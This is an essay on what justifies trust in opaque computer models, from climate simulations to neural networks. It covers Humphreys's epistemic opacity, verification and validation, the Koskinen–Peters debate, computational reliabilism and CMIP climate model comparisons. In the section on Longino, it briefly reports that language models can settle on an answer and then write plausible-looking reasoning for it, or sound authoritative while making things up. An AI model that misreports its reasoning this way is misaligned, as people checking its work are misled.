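# Trusting opaque models through the institutions and practices that produce them

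## What makes a model opaque, and what it would take to trust it

Scientists, engineers and governments act on the output of computer models that no person can check step by step. Forecasters issue storm warnings because a program predicted a storm, and American weapons laboratories, which no longer test warheads by exploding them, assess them partly by running simulations. These people still have reasons to believe the output, and several philosophers and sociologists hold that the reasons lie largely outside the program, in the community that built it, the older code it was built from, organised comparisons with other models and the criticism of experts. The question of what justifies such trust now arises for artificial intelligence too, where a few companies build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and keep much of their process secret.

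Philosophers use the word *warrant* for whatever justifies a belief. The belief at issue here is only that a model's output is good enough for a stated use, such as deciding whether to evacuate a town. Philosophers also distinguish *reliance* from *trust*. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a thing or person will perform, while trust is placed in an agent who can answer for a failure and could betray the person who trusts them.

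### A simulation in miniature

In the narrow sense, a computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg gives this definition in his version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computer Simulations in Science*. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists pioneered the method just after the Second World War.

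Take a wind that carries moist air along a line. Write q for the grams of water vapour in each kilogram of air and u for the wind speed. If nothing adds or removes water, physics gives

∂q/∂t = −u ∂q/∂x

In words, the humidity at a spot changes as fast as the wind brings in air of a different humidity. The equation holds at every point and every instant, and no computer can store infinitely many of either. So the modeller cuts the line into boxes, say 10 kilometres long, gives each box a single value of q, and moves time forward in jumps of 250 seconds:

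new q = old q + (u Δt/Δx) × (upwind q − old q)

Here Δt is the length of the jump and Δx the length of the box. With a wind of 10 metres per second, the factor u Δt/Δx comes to 0.25. A box that holds 8 grams, beside an upwind box that holds 12, therefore holds 9 after one jump. The computer does this for every box and then begins again from the new values. (This equation is easy enough to solve exactly with a pencil. The equations of a real atmosphere are not, which is the usual reason for simulating.)

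Clouds are harder, because many of them are smaller than the box. In the encyclopedia entry's example, the box covers 100 square kilometres, and its average humidity does not neatly determine its average cloudiness, although the two rise together. The modeller has to write a rule that links them. The rule might give no cloud up to 8 grams and then cover a further eighth of the sky for each extra gram, so that the box with 9 grams is one-eighth cloudy. Climate scientists call such a rule a parameterization, and theirs are much more sophisticated than this one. But somebody chose the figure of one-eighth, probably after several tries, because it made the clouds come out about right, and not because it follows from any law of physics.

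### Opacity from complexity and opacity from secrecy

Anyone can check that arithmetic. But a square 1,000 kilometres on a side holds 10,000 of the same boxes, and simulating a day takes about 346 jumps. The program therefore performs about 3.5 million updates for one quantity in one layer of air. Working without sleep, a person who checked one update every ten seconds would need about 400 days to cover one day of weather.

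The philosopher Paul Humphreys named this situation epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the steps that matter to its result. The definition is deliberately relative because which steps matter can vary from person to person, much as one mathematician wants a line of a proof spelled out and another finds it too trivial to mention. In a stronger form, a process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those steps. Humphreys thinks most of computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them.

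Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, interpret "impossible" here as a limit on creatures with finite time, space and mental capacity. It cannot mean a logical contradiction, since a very patient and long-lived checker is logically possible. They also distinguish two ways a person can fail to check a computation. The machine may generate and discard the steps too quickly for the person to have access to them, or the person may have every step on paper and still be unable to survey them all and check that each is correct. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, treats opacity as a matter of degree. The 400-day check suggests why, since a large team could complete it but could not check a full climate model.

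Julian Newman, whose argument Durán and Formanek discuss, regards opacity as a symptom of bad software engineering and holds that well-designed modular code is not opaque. They reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers hide the details of one layer so that others can work on the next. Both points seem right, and they are compatible. Well-designed code makes errors easier to find, but no one can follow the millions of steps it runs.

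Secrecy can also make a program opaque, however simple the program is. If a company kept the ten-line moisture program secret, outsiders would not know its steps, even though a schoolchild could follow them. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished machine learning's opacity due to deliberate secrecy from its opacity due to the scale and workings of the algorithms, and she counted a lack of technical training as a third source. Humphreys's weaker definition covers both secret and complex programs, because under it a program is opaque to anyone who doesn't know its steps. Essential opacity can come only from complexity, because it depends on what the person is and not on circumstances such as being denied access to the code.

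Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, but experts who can study a complex program may still be unable to follow it from end to end. A frontier AI model is opaque in both ways. Its behaviour depends on an enormous quantity of numbers that nobody, including its developer, can interpret as reasons, and the developer commonly withholds those numbers and the training data. This secrecy also makes the complexity harder to deal with, because it keeps outsiders from trying the indirect checks that scientists use on programs they cannot follow.

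### Verification, validation and what they leave open

The standard names for those indirect checks are verification and validation. *Believable Fake* (Hutchinson, 2016), a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, gives the definitions used by the US weapons simulation programme. *Verification* confirms that a code correctly carries out the intended algorithms, and *validation* confirms that its predictions adequately represent measured phenomena. The talk describes verification as mathematics, checking that the equations are solved correctly, and validation as physics, checking that they are the correct equations.

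The moisture program fails a verification test. After two jumps, or 500 seconds, the moist air has travelled 5 kilometres, half the length of the first box, so the next box should still hold 8 grams. The program gives 8.25, because after the first jump it spreads the extra gram evenly through the first box and then moves part of it onward. If the modeller halves the length of both the boxes and the jumps, the spurious moisture falls from 0.25 grams to about 0.11. The exact answer is known in this case. When it isn't, the most important technique, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is probably this kind of refinement, in which the modeller makes the grid finer and checks whether the output settles, and how fast.

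Validation would require measuring humidity and cloud, which is difficult. People mostly simulate what they cannot easily observe, whether because an experiment is impossible, too expensive or unethical. Modellers can compare parts of a simulation with laboratory experiments, but there are often few measurements for checking the whole. Hutchinson distinguishes validation, which assesses a model under the conditions of the validation experiments, from *credibility*, which concerns its adequacy under conditions nobody has tested and is ultimately a matter of judgment. He wants every decision to draw on physical tests and expert judgment as well as computation. The question matters to his laboratory because the last American nuclear test took place in 1992.

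Even where data exist, a model's agreement with them may show little. The philosopher Wendy Parker complains that much model evaluation amounts to setting output and observations side by side, with little argument about what the match shows. (Hutchinson jokingly calls this habit the "Eyeball Norm".) Parker would instead ask a harder question, taken from the statistics of experiment, about whether the simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false. If someone adjusts a cloud rule until it matches last year's satellite pictures, the match is guaranteed, so it is weak evidence about a warmer climate.

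### Winsberg's three features, and whether they are new

Winsberg argued around 2000 that philosophers of science had little to offer here because they had concentrated on how evidence supports theories. Simulators mostly start from theories that nobody doubts, but the long series of inferences from the theory to a particular result still needs support. Winsberg described these inferences as downward, motley and autonomous. They are *downward* because they run from accepted theory to particular phenomena, so the theory's credibility partly carries over to the result. They are *motley* because they draw on parameterizations, numerical methods, deliberate fictions, compilers, hardware and a great deal of trial and error as well as theory. They are *autonomous* because there are too few observations to settle, by comparison alone, whether the results are good.

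Together, these features make a model's warrant depend less on theory and more on the people who do the modelling. In the example, physics supports the transport equation, but the grid scheme and the eighth of cloud per gram do not follow from that equation, and sparse data cannot fully confirm them. The remaining support comes from the techniques' record, since modellers have used this scheme for years on many problems and know where it goes wrong. Drawing on Ian Hacking, a philosopher of experiment, Winsberg holds that modelling techniques, like laboratory instruments, build up credentials over a long period and become bound to a tradition.

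The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) warns against thinking that a technique earns credentials merely by being used. Similarly, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object to basing trust entirely on the modellers' skill, because people who consult an oracle also have confidence in its practitioners. An account of simulation has to explain how scientists differ from those practitioners. A tradition can justify trust in its techniques only if its members would have noticed and dropped the ones that failed.

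The philosophers Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, think that none of this is new. Scientists working with pencil and paper also start from theory without deducing their models from it, and they too add fudge factors, as in the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus. The three features also don't make a result credible. Real-business-cycle models in economics have all three, and economists do not generally regard their results as reliable. Winsberg told Frigg and Reiss that he had meant the features as facts that any good account of simulation must explain, and on that reading they largely agree with him. They still think the problem divides cleanly into a mathematical question, whether the computer's solution is close enough to the true one, and a question that applies to any model, whether its equations represent the world.

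Winsberg replies that the novelty lies in having all three features at once. His better reply is that equations and method can't be cleanly divided in practice, because modellers choose equations partly for what a computer can handle and then adjust the two together. In the moisture program, for example, the false 8.25 grams produces a wisp of cloud where the sky should be clear. A modeller who saw clear sky in the satellite picture could remove the wisp by raising the cloud threshold from 8 grams to 8.25. The output would then match the picture, but only because an error in the cloud rule hid the error in the transport scheme. Johannes Lenhard has described a real case, the Arakawa operator, in which the choice of equations cancelled errors from the grid.

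Frigg and Reiss concede more than their thesis suggests. They write that when a model with an exact solution fails, the fault must lie in its assumptions, whereas a computational model may fail because of its assumptions, its algorithm or both. Even when a computational model succeeds, two mistakes may have cancelled out, so it is risky to apply it to conditions where nobody has data. They recognise this as the old Duhem problem, that a failed test of several assumptions together does not show which one is false, and they agree that the problem is new to models in this form.

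Humphreys finds the novelty in opacity. Frigg and Reiss imagine a mathematician who finds an exact solution to an equation that people now solve by computer, and they say that the model's relation to the world would stay the same. Humphreys answers that the opacity between model and application would disappear. He seems to have the stronger argument, at least for anyone who has to decide whether to act on a result, because that person could then check the derivation instead of relying on tests and other people's competence. For that decision, being able to check matters much more than whether opacity counts as a new problem for philosophy.

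### From simulations to trained networks

Engineers build a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, without starting from equations for its subject matter. They set up a long chain of simple arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure repeatedly alters the weights until the output fits a large body of examples. Nearly all the weights in a typical network lack a basis in theory, whereas the moisture program had one cloud rule without such a basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates simulation with fields where scientists can to some extent assume established principles and causal connections, and machine learning with problems where such connections are unknown or absent. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extending Ourselves*, a review of Humphreys's earlier book, mentions a form of opacity close to the network's,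 in which no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs. Every multiplication in a network is explicit, but the multiplications are not steps in a method that anyone wrote down for solving the problem. Engineers can verify that the code performs the arithmetic correctly, but there is usually no further equation that the answer should satisfy. Theory also provides little reason to trust the network, so trust depends mostly on validation, and nobody can list in advance all the uses for which a general-purpose model would need validating. Simulation and machine learning do overlap, since climate modellers have begun to try neural networks in place of cloud parameterizations. Kawamleh, a philosopher who has examined several of these attempts, doubts that the networks are as reliable as models with a physical basis.

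If theory gives little reason to trust a trained network, more of that reason has to come from the practices around it. Climate modellers and others who build simulations have had decades to develop such practices, mostly where their peers could see them. It is much less clear whether models that a few companies build in secret have comparable support. If they don't, it is also unclear what audits, published weights and tests by outsiders would have to provide. The answers depend on what the checkers can see, whether they could build such a model themselves, how independent they are in money, staff and method, whether anyone tests the model against facts outside it, and what happens when a checker objects.

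## How philosophers think institutions can justify reliance on a model

A physicist on a large experiment relies on results from colleagues whose work she lacks the training to check. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig asked what justifies this reliance, and the current dispute about AI in science grew out of the answers.

### Trust between scientists

As Koskinen reports in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), Hardwig observes that modern research teams produce results that no single member could fully vouch for, and that members cannot check everything their colleagues contribute. He concludes that either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it even though she relies on trust in the others in place of much of the evidence.

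Scientists need to trust their colleagues as well as rely on them, because colleagues can betray them. The philosopher Annette Baier used the possibility of betrayal to distinguish trust from mere reliance. A scientist depends on her colleagues not to invent data or steal ideas, which a centrifuge cannot do, although it may break down. Torsten Wilholt adds that researchers make value judgments on one another's behalf. For example, a toxicologist has to decide how many odd readings to discard. If she discards many, she may miss a real poison, but if she keeps them all, she may wrongly conclude that a harmless drug is toxic. Colleagues who use her figure accept her choice between those risks, often without knowing that she made one.

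Koskinen calls the position that grew from this work the *necessary trust view*. Its defenders think trust should be backed by controls. Scientists train newcomers, argue over results, review papers before publication and keep records that let another expert check the work later. Sanford Goldberg describes the people who do this as policing the community. But they must be trusted too, since an editor cannot watch an anonymous referee to make sure she reads the whole paper. The controls make trust reasonable only where they work, and they never remove the need for it. A journal whose referees never ask for data, for example, gets little protection from peer review.

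### Koskinen's argument that opaque AI breaks the network

Scientists use many instruments they do not understand. The usual explanation is that scientists trust the people who designed and built the instruments, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers and not the bridge. Koskinen argues that this explanation fails for much of today's AI.

1. A scientist may rely on an instrument she does not understand only if some trustworthy person understands it and takes responsibility for it.
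2. Many AI applications are essentially opaque, even to their developers.
3. Nobody can take full responsibility for an instrument that is opaque to everyone.
4. The application cannot take responsibility either, because it is not an agent who can answer for what it does.
5. A scientist who relies on such an application therefore depends on something for which no one can fully answer, and trust between scientists does not cover the gap.

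Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no account that fits both these tools and the need for trust, not that scientists should give up the tools. She doesn't object when a scientist takes a hypothesis from an opaque model and then justifies it by other means. She sets aside opacity that comes from trade secrets as a separate matter.

One of her examples is a small, round, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and his colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When someone puts a printed copy in a scene, the classifiers label the picture a toaster, whatever else it contains. Nobody is entirely sure why. A biologist would notice if her software labelled a seagull a toaster, but she might well miss a subtler mistake, and no developer could tell her where to look for it.

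As stated, the argument applies to much more than AI. Humphreys counted most computational science as essentially opaque to humans, so by the same reasoning nobody could be responsible for a weather forecast. Either that has been true for decades, or responsibility does not require complete knowledge of the process.

### Peters on what responsibility requires

Peters (2024) defends the claim in the title of *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*. He also notes that many machine-learning methods, such as linear regression and decision trees, are transparent and often perform as well as neural networks on well-structured data. That makes the problem smaller, but it doesn't help much with general-purpose language models, which have no transparent substitute.

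Peters's main point is that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument depends on requiring full understanding, but Peters thinks the necessary trust view requires only control, which developers can exercise. He points out that parents are commonly liable for the damage a three-year-old does, although they do not know everything that goes on in the child's brain. He also notes that researchers are not fully transparent to themselves, as Koskinen agrees, so if responsibility required full understanding, no researcher could answer for her own conclusions.

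The example of the child proves less than Peters needs. A parent can pay for a broken window without being able to vouch for the child's story of how it broke, but a scientist who relies on a model needs somebody to vouch for its output. The example of the researcher is better because it concerns making scientific claims. Koskinen replies that scientists do not accept a claim just because of what went on in someone's head. A chemist may dream up the structure of a molecule, but her colleagues want public evidence for it. Koskinen says there may be no such separate justification for an opaque model's output.

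Peters replies that researchers' stated reasons are often rationalisations after the fact, and that explainable-AI tools, which give an approximate account of why a model produced its answer, can supply rationalisations too. This reply seems weak, because the chemist's rationalisation is still an argument about the molecule, which others can test whatever led her to it. The tool's explanation is about the model, and an accurate one may show only that the model relied on the wrong thing. But Koskinen's contrast also matters less wherever scientists can check the output directly, since the check then serves as the public justification. *Of Opaque Oracles*, another reply to Koskinen, makes a similar argument using the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 as its example.

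Peters can still argue that models can be policed, since developers can validate them, test their robustness and track their records, and independent auditors can check that they did so. He concedes that these controls may not yet be as comprehensive or powerful as those on individual scientists. He also warns that philosophers who say nobody can take responsibility for an opaque system risk excusing the companies that chose to build and sell it. The warning is fair, but whether a company controls its model well enough is a question of fact, and outsiders need some way to find out.

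### Computational reliabilism and its indicators

Durán and Formanek's account does not require anyone to understand the whole process. It adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable in this sense.

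Goldman does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think a scientist who appeals to a verification procedure must give reasons for thinking it reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated that starts from a random arrangement of residents is untrustworthy if its random-number generator does not produce random numbers. So each method needs support from another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

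They name four sources of reliability. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts a longer list of *reliability indicators* into three types: technical performance, scientific practice and the "social construction of reliability". The table combines the two lists and adds where other people are involved.

| Indicator | What it consists of | Where other people come in |
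|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checks of the mathematics, and comparison of output with measurements | Specialists must agree which tests suit the task, and someone must report the results honestly |
| Robustness analysis | A search for results that models with different structures share | Experts judge whether the models differ enough |
| Record of successes and failures | Methods that worked survive, and methods that failed fall out of use | Practitioners must report failures and remember them |
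| Expert knowledge | The skill and judgment of those who build and use the program | People become experts by joining a group of experts |
| Fit with established science | Use of accepted concepts, theories and causal relations | The field settles what counts as accepted |
| Debate, testing and replication | Acceptance, restriction or rejection of the output by others | The whole indicator is social |

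Durán classes only the bottom row as social construction, though he acknowledges social elements elsewhere. The right-hand column suggests that the rows differ in degree. A comparison with measurements depends less on opinion than a debate does, but a reader who did not run the comparison still depends on the person who did.

The indicators also differ in strength. Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but they make an exception for climate science, where scarce data make expert judgment more important. Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the world into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the regional model simulated infections in 5 to 10 per cent more of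 the population. Because the models had different structures, their agreement on timing is some evidence for that result, but it can't reveal mistakes in the starting conditions, which the modellers had made identical.

Durán argues against relying on accuracy alone, using the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán reads this as about 95 per cent correct answers, but it is the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so they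 could argue that overfitting did not explain the original result. Durán objects that criminality is a legal and social category, and that the network used no knowledge of law, psychology or society. The score shows that something distinguished the two sets of photographs, but it gives no reason to believe that someone with a certain kind of mouth is a criminal.

A program can do well on both performance and theory and still need outside criticism. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs, suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, to researchers as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences and expose some patients to other infections. The researchers who had proposed it largely accepted the concern, and according to Durán later laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. The debate established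 the conditions under which doctors could use the program's suggestion.

Durán admits that computational reliabilism has no rule for weighing the indicators of reliability or for deciding between them when they conflict. Also, a model that is reliable in one place is not necessarily reliable in another. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, the local doctors' best diagnoses.

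Koskinen also objects that the 2018 version fails to separate trust from reliance and leaves out responsibility. The objection is correct but probably not fatal, because the two accounts can be combined. A scientist can rely on the model because tests indicate that it is reliable, and trust the people who ran and reported the tests. Those people can lie or be careless, and others can hold them to account. They need to understand their tests, but not everything inside the model. If the only testers work for the company that sells the model, however, the scientist has to trust a single party with a stake in the results.

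### Credentials that a community awards itself

The record of past successes needs separate scrutiny, because researchers who use simulations often rely on it when measurements are missing. Durán and Formanek adopt Winsberg's claim that modelling techniques earn credentials over time, as laboratory instruments do. But Hacking, from whom Winsberg took the idea, also argued that a mature laboratory science becomes *self-vindicating*: its theories, apparatus and methods of analysis adjust to one another until they agree. He meant this to explain why such sciences are so stable, but it is also a reason to be cautious about using a record as evidence. If the same group builds a tool, chooses the problems to try it on and decides what counts as success, a long record may show only that the group's practices fit together.

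Durán is more optimistic. He holds that visibly successful practices tend to endure and less successful ones tend to disappear. His own example of a failure suggests that this depends on failures being noticed. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients radiation overdoses because its makers had not thoroughly validated its software and had included no backup safety mechanism. The case changed how programmers worked, and the patients' injuries were evidence of failure that did not depend on the programmers' own standards. When a model fails in a way that its users cannot see, the practice that caused the failure can survive.

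Symons and Alvarado argue that simulations should not be trusted by default. In daily life people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, and some philosophers have extended that entitlement to computers. But scientific investigation has stricter norms than ordinary conversation, Symons and Alvarado argue, and a simulation is not an expert to whom one owes the benefit of the doubt. They hold that trust in its results should rest on empirical evidence, sound engineering and established theory. Language models make default trust more tempting because they answer in sentences. As Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), these models can sound authoritative even when they are making something up.

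### Criticism that has to get an answer

Helen Longino explains how a community's endorsement of its own results might be more than self-certification. Evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and researchers cannot be aware of all of theirs. People who do not share an assumption are the most likely to notice it. So a community's results deserve belief to the extent that its assumptions are open to criticism and can change in response. Longino sets four conditions for this. The community needs recognised venues for criticism. Its members' beliefs must change over time in response to that criticism. Critics and defenders need publicly known standards to appeal to. Intellectual authority must be shared equally enough that arguments prevail on their merits rather than through their authors' power.

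The baricitinib debate comes close to meeting these conditions. The face classifier case is less encouraging. Critics had a venue in which to object that Wu and Zhang had made an unstated assumption about what crime is. Wu and Zhang published a reply, but in it they defended machine learning as neutral "like most technologies", and on Durán's reading they kept the assumption.

A group could satisfy all four of Longino's conditions and still be wrong if its standards never required it to check its claims against the world. The conditions therefore work best as an addition to testing. They also don't account for critics who have equal standing but less information, as critics of a secret model usually do.

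Recent writers have applied this approach to language models. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) develops a theory of "collective epistemology", which concerns how warrant is spread across groups of people. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research discuss what they call epistemic AI agents, systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and alter the information other people find. They want these agents to be demonstrably competent, to make claims that others could prove wrong, and to behave as honest inquirers would, for instance by admitting what they do not know. On request, an agent should supply an audit trail listing its evidence, its tools, its criteria for vetting sources and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

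Readers believe a methods section partly because its author would face consequences for inventing it, whereas a model faces no such consequences for the reasoning it writes out. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models can settle on an answer first and then write plausible reasoning for it, so someone other than the model has to check that reasoning. They ask for expert-supervised tests with agreed thresholds before wide deployment. But when an agent comes to know more than people do, they would judge whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent instead of whether its answers are accurate. Plausible, consistent reasoning can still be false, so this judgment would have to depend mostly on testability.

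They also worry about what happens when agents consult one another. Agents that learned from overlapping data may frame questions and weigh evidence in the same way, so material from several agents could look like independent confirmation when it is not. A company that uses one of its models to check another faces a similar problem.

Institutions may also be opaque. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* describes health services, legal systems and other large bodies that have become hard for outsiders to assess, so that people cannot tell how these bodies got from the data to a decision. An audit firm or a government institute could become opaque in the same way. Using an institution to justify reliance on a model helps only if people can find out how the institution works.

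### Five questions to put to any case

All these accounts depend on conditions that hold only in some places. The necessary trust view relies on records that another expert could inspect, so the first question is what the checkers can see. A published paper, a model's code and an interview with its developers allow very different checks. Koskinen could set secrecy aside, but it matters here because it limits what the checkers can see.

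Access is of little use to people who cannot judge what they find. If responsibility means controlling a process properly, as Peters proposes, a checker has to know what proper control looks like, and people learn much of that by building such systems. It therefore matters whether the checkers could build a comparable model themselves. Those who can could also attempt a replication, which is one of the indicators on Durán's list.

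Because institutions can vindicate themselves, it matters whether checkers are independent in money, staff and method. Independence of method matters because a checker who uses the developer's tools may repeat the developer's mistakes, just as the two epidemic models would have shared any error in their starting conditions. Independence in money and staff matters because checkers are people, who can betray those who trust them. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract or a job at the company has a motive to be lenient.

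Computational reliabilism and Symons and Alvarado's objection both raise the question of whether anyone tests the model against facts outside it and for its intended use. The face classifier shows why the intended use matters, since the photographs were facts outside the network but had no bearing on who is a criminal.

The last question is what happens when a checker objects. The objection might lead to a correction, a delayed release, a lost licence or nothing at all. Longino demands a response to criticism, and a developer that publishes an objection but changes neither the model nor its own claims has provided a venue for criticism without responding to it. The distinction between trust and reliance also makes this question important, because people can in practice only rely on a company, not trust it, if nobody can hold it to account.

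## Climate models: shared code, model families and organised comparison

For decades, climate scientists have worked with programs that no one knows in full. A general circulation model, which simulates how air and water move around the planet, can have several million lines of code, as Jebeile and Crucifix note in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (2020). Specialists from different fields write its modules for the atmosphere, the oceans, sea ice and land. According to O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, no scientist on the team fully knows how colleagues designed, tuned and tested every part, and scientists at other centres know less. But outsiders can run a model if its owners publish it, and they can compare its behaviour with that of other models in the same experiment.

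### A community model

One widely used public model comes from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado. NCAR opened in 1960, and a consortium of universities runs it for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, according to CPR News' *As the Trump administration targets NCAR, scientists rally to defend the ‘mothership’* (2026). Akira Kasahara and Warren Washington joined NCAR in 1963 and began building a model of the global atmosphere. In 1983 NCAR released the Community Climate Model to researchers everywhere, with manuals that set out the equations, the algorithms and what each subroutine did. "Community" meant that university scientists could run the program, change it and report problems. Later versions added an ocean, sea ice and a more detailed land surface, and NCAR has called the combined model the Community Earth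 System Model (CESM) since 2010.

The programmers of the 1983 model took the part that computes the winds from outside NCAR, first from an Australian model and then from one at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. When they switched, they kept their rules for clouds and radiation so that the simulated climate would stay much the same. A *code lineage* is a history like this, in which each model inherits parts and assumptions from earlier ones. Many people have used inherited code and had a chance to find its mistakes, but any mistake they missed passes to every later model that uses the code.

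Rerunning a published model is a limited test of its results. The simulated weather is chaotic and modellers adapt their code to particular supercomputers, so the same program with the same inputs can give different output on another machine. *Credibility via Coupling* (Mayernik, 2021) describes a 2020 workshop on this problem, where participants quickly gave up on bit-for-bit repetition. They asked instead whether the same features came back, such as whether tornadoes formed again under the same conditions. A rerun also repeats the model's assumptions, so an independent check requires a different model.

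### An intercomparison, step by step

In 1978, 81 scientists from ten countries met in Washington to compare climate models. The field was still small enough for the people who built the models to discuss in person how they differed. One of them, Stephen Schneider, suggested as a "first law of climate modeling" that anyone who wants to trace cause and effect should make only one change to a model at a time.

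The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) gave up that rule for the sake of scale. The World Climate Research Programme, an international body, started it around 1990. Thirty-one groups took part, nearly every group in the world that modelled the atmosphere. Their models differed in many ways at once, but every group went through the same procedure, which later projects have kept:

1. The organisers set a common experiment. AMIP gave every group the same observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, so differences in the results had to come from the rest of the model.
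2. Each centre runs its own model on its own computers. In recent rounds this has taken months or years.
3. Each centre converts its output to an agreed format, with the same grid, variable names, units and signs. In one later round the list of requested output covered more than 400 variables and filled 133 pages.
4. An archive that is separate from the modelling centres stores the output and makes it available. For AMIP, staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California collected and checked it.
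5. Researchers, most of whom did not build the models, compare the results with one another and with observations. AMIP had 26 diagnostic subprojects for this.

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which dates from 1995 and began its first round in 1996, compares models that combine the atmosphere and ocean. In one experiment, each group simulates the twentieth century with and without human emissions of greenhouse gases and airborne particles. According to Mayernik, no model reproduces the observed warming without these emissions. The experiment tests the models against observations, but modellers knew the temperature record when they chose their parameters, which weakens the test.

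By the sixth round, CMIP6, there were 23 specialised projects alongside a core set of experiments that all participants ran. CMIP7, now in progress, is arranged similarly, with an early batch of runs timed for the next report of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

Centres volunteer for this work partly to learn how their models compare with others, as AI companies do with leaderboards. An organiser of the early rounds told Mayernik that sponsors in Washington wanted to know whether the model they were paying for was state of the art. Once one or two centres had joined, the organiser recalled, the others did not want to be left out. A Brazilian team used the requirements of CMIP5, the fifth round, to evaluate a model that had never taken part. At another centre, modellers do an AMIP run whenever they change their model, to see where it stands.

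CMIP collects the output of climate models but not their code, so outsiders can use its archive to see how a model behaves but not why. A contributor to the IPCC's 2007 report wrote that keeping the archive separate from the modelling centres and having independent groups do most of the analysis had added to confidence in the results. The checkers are less independent financially, since governments fund both the archive and many of the models.

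### Rules and the machinery to carry them out

Mayernik, who works at NCAR, attributes the credibility of these comparisons to what he calls *institution and infrastructure coupling*. Institutions here are rules, committees and conditions of membership, and infrastructure is formats, software and networks. He argues that organisers have to develop them together, and gives several examples of what happened when one lagged behind the other.

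One example is provenance, the record of which version of which model produced a file. The designers of the CMIP3 archive knew they would need this record and that it would be hard to add later. One of them told Mayernik that, as he or she understood it, the US Department of Energy had told the team not to focus on it. After CMIP3, scientists raised concerns about tracking model versions, and for CMIP5 the modelling centres typically had to spend several weeks on documentation.

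Storing and sharing the data was also difficult. For CMIP3 the organisers sent hard disks to the centres, which filled them and mailed them back. By CMIP5 the data passed through fifteen linked sites on four continents, and the centres had to install and run large new software systems, a change that one participant called a nightmare. A security breach in 2015 took the network offline for about six months. It corrupted no data, but users had to wait or get the results informally. For CMIP6 the organisers set up a panel to oversee the archive's standards and security.

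Mayernik uses "credibility" to mean the quality of inspiring belief. This is weaker than warrant, because people might believe a well-kept archive of models that all made the same mistake. The archive and its committees contribute to warrant when they help people catch mistakes, and Mayernik describes a case at NCAR where they did. While the NCAR team was preparing a new version of its model for CMIP6, many trial runs produced twentieth-century temperatures that did not follow the observed rise. The team did nearly 300 runs with different settings and inputs, and found that the model behaved differently with the new emissions data that CMIP had issued to everyone than with the CMIP5 data. The team traced the difference mainly to the model's clouds, which form around the kind of particles the emissions data describe.

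Either the data or the model could have been at fault. CMIP had already reissued the emissions data to restore missing entries and correct gridding errors that users, including the NCAR team, had found. One scientist said in 2017 that the team needed to settle the matter with the CMIP organisers before it began its official runs, but nobody found a further error that required another release. Objections can therefore lead to corrections in the shared data, but they have no comparable effect on a model, because CMIP accepts any model that meets its technical requirements and the modelling centre decides what to do about a poor comparison.

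The new NCAR model also had a higher *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Other CMIP6 groups found the same in their new models. Their agreement is stronger evidence for a higher sensitivity if they reached it independently.

### Model families and the effective number of models

CMIP6 includes more than 60 named models, compared with about 40 in CMIP5. But models with different names are not always different models, as Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues explain in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* (2023). A centre may submit several variants of one model, and a new group may begin by running a version of another group's model. Established centres also share parts, such as the sea-ice program CICE, which several models contain.

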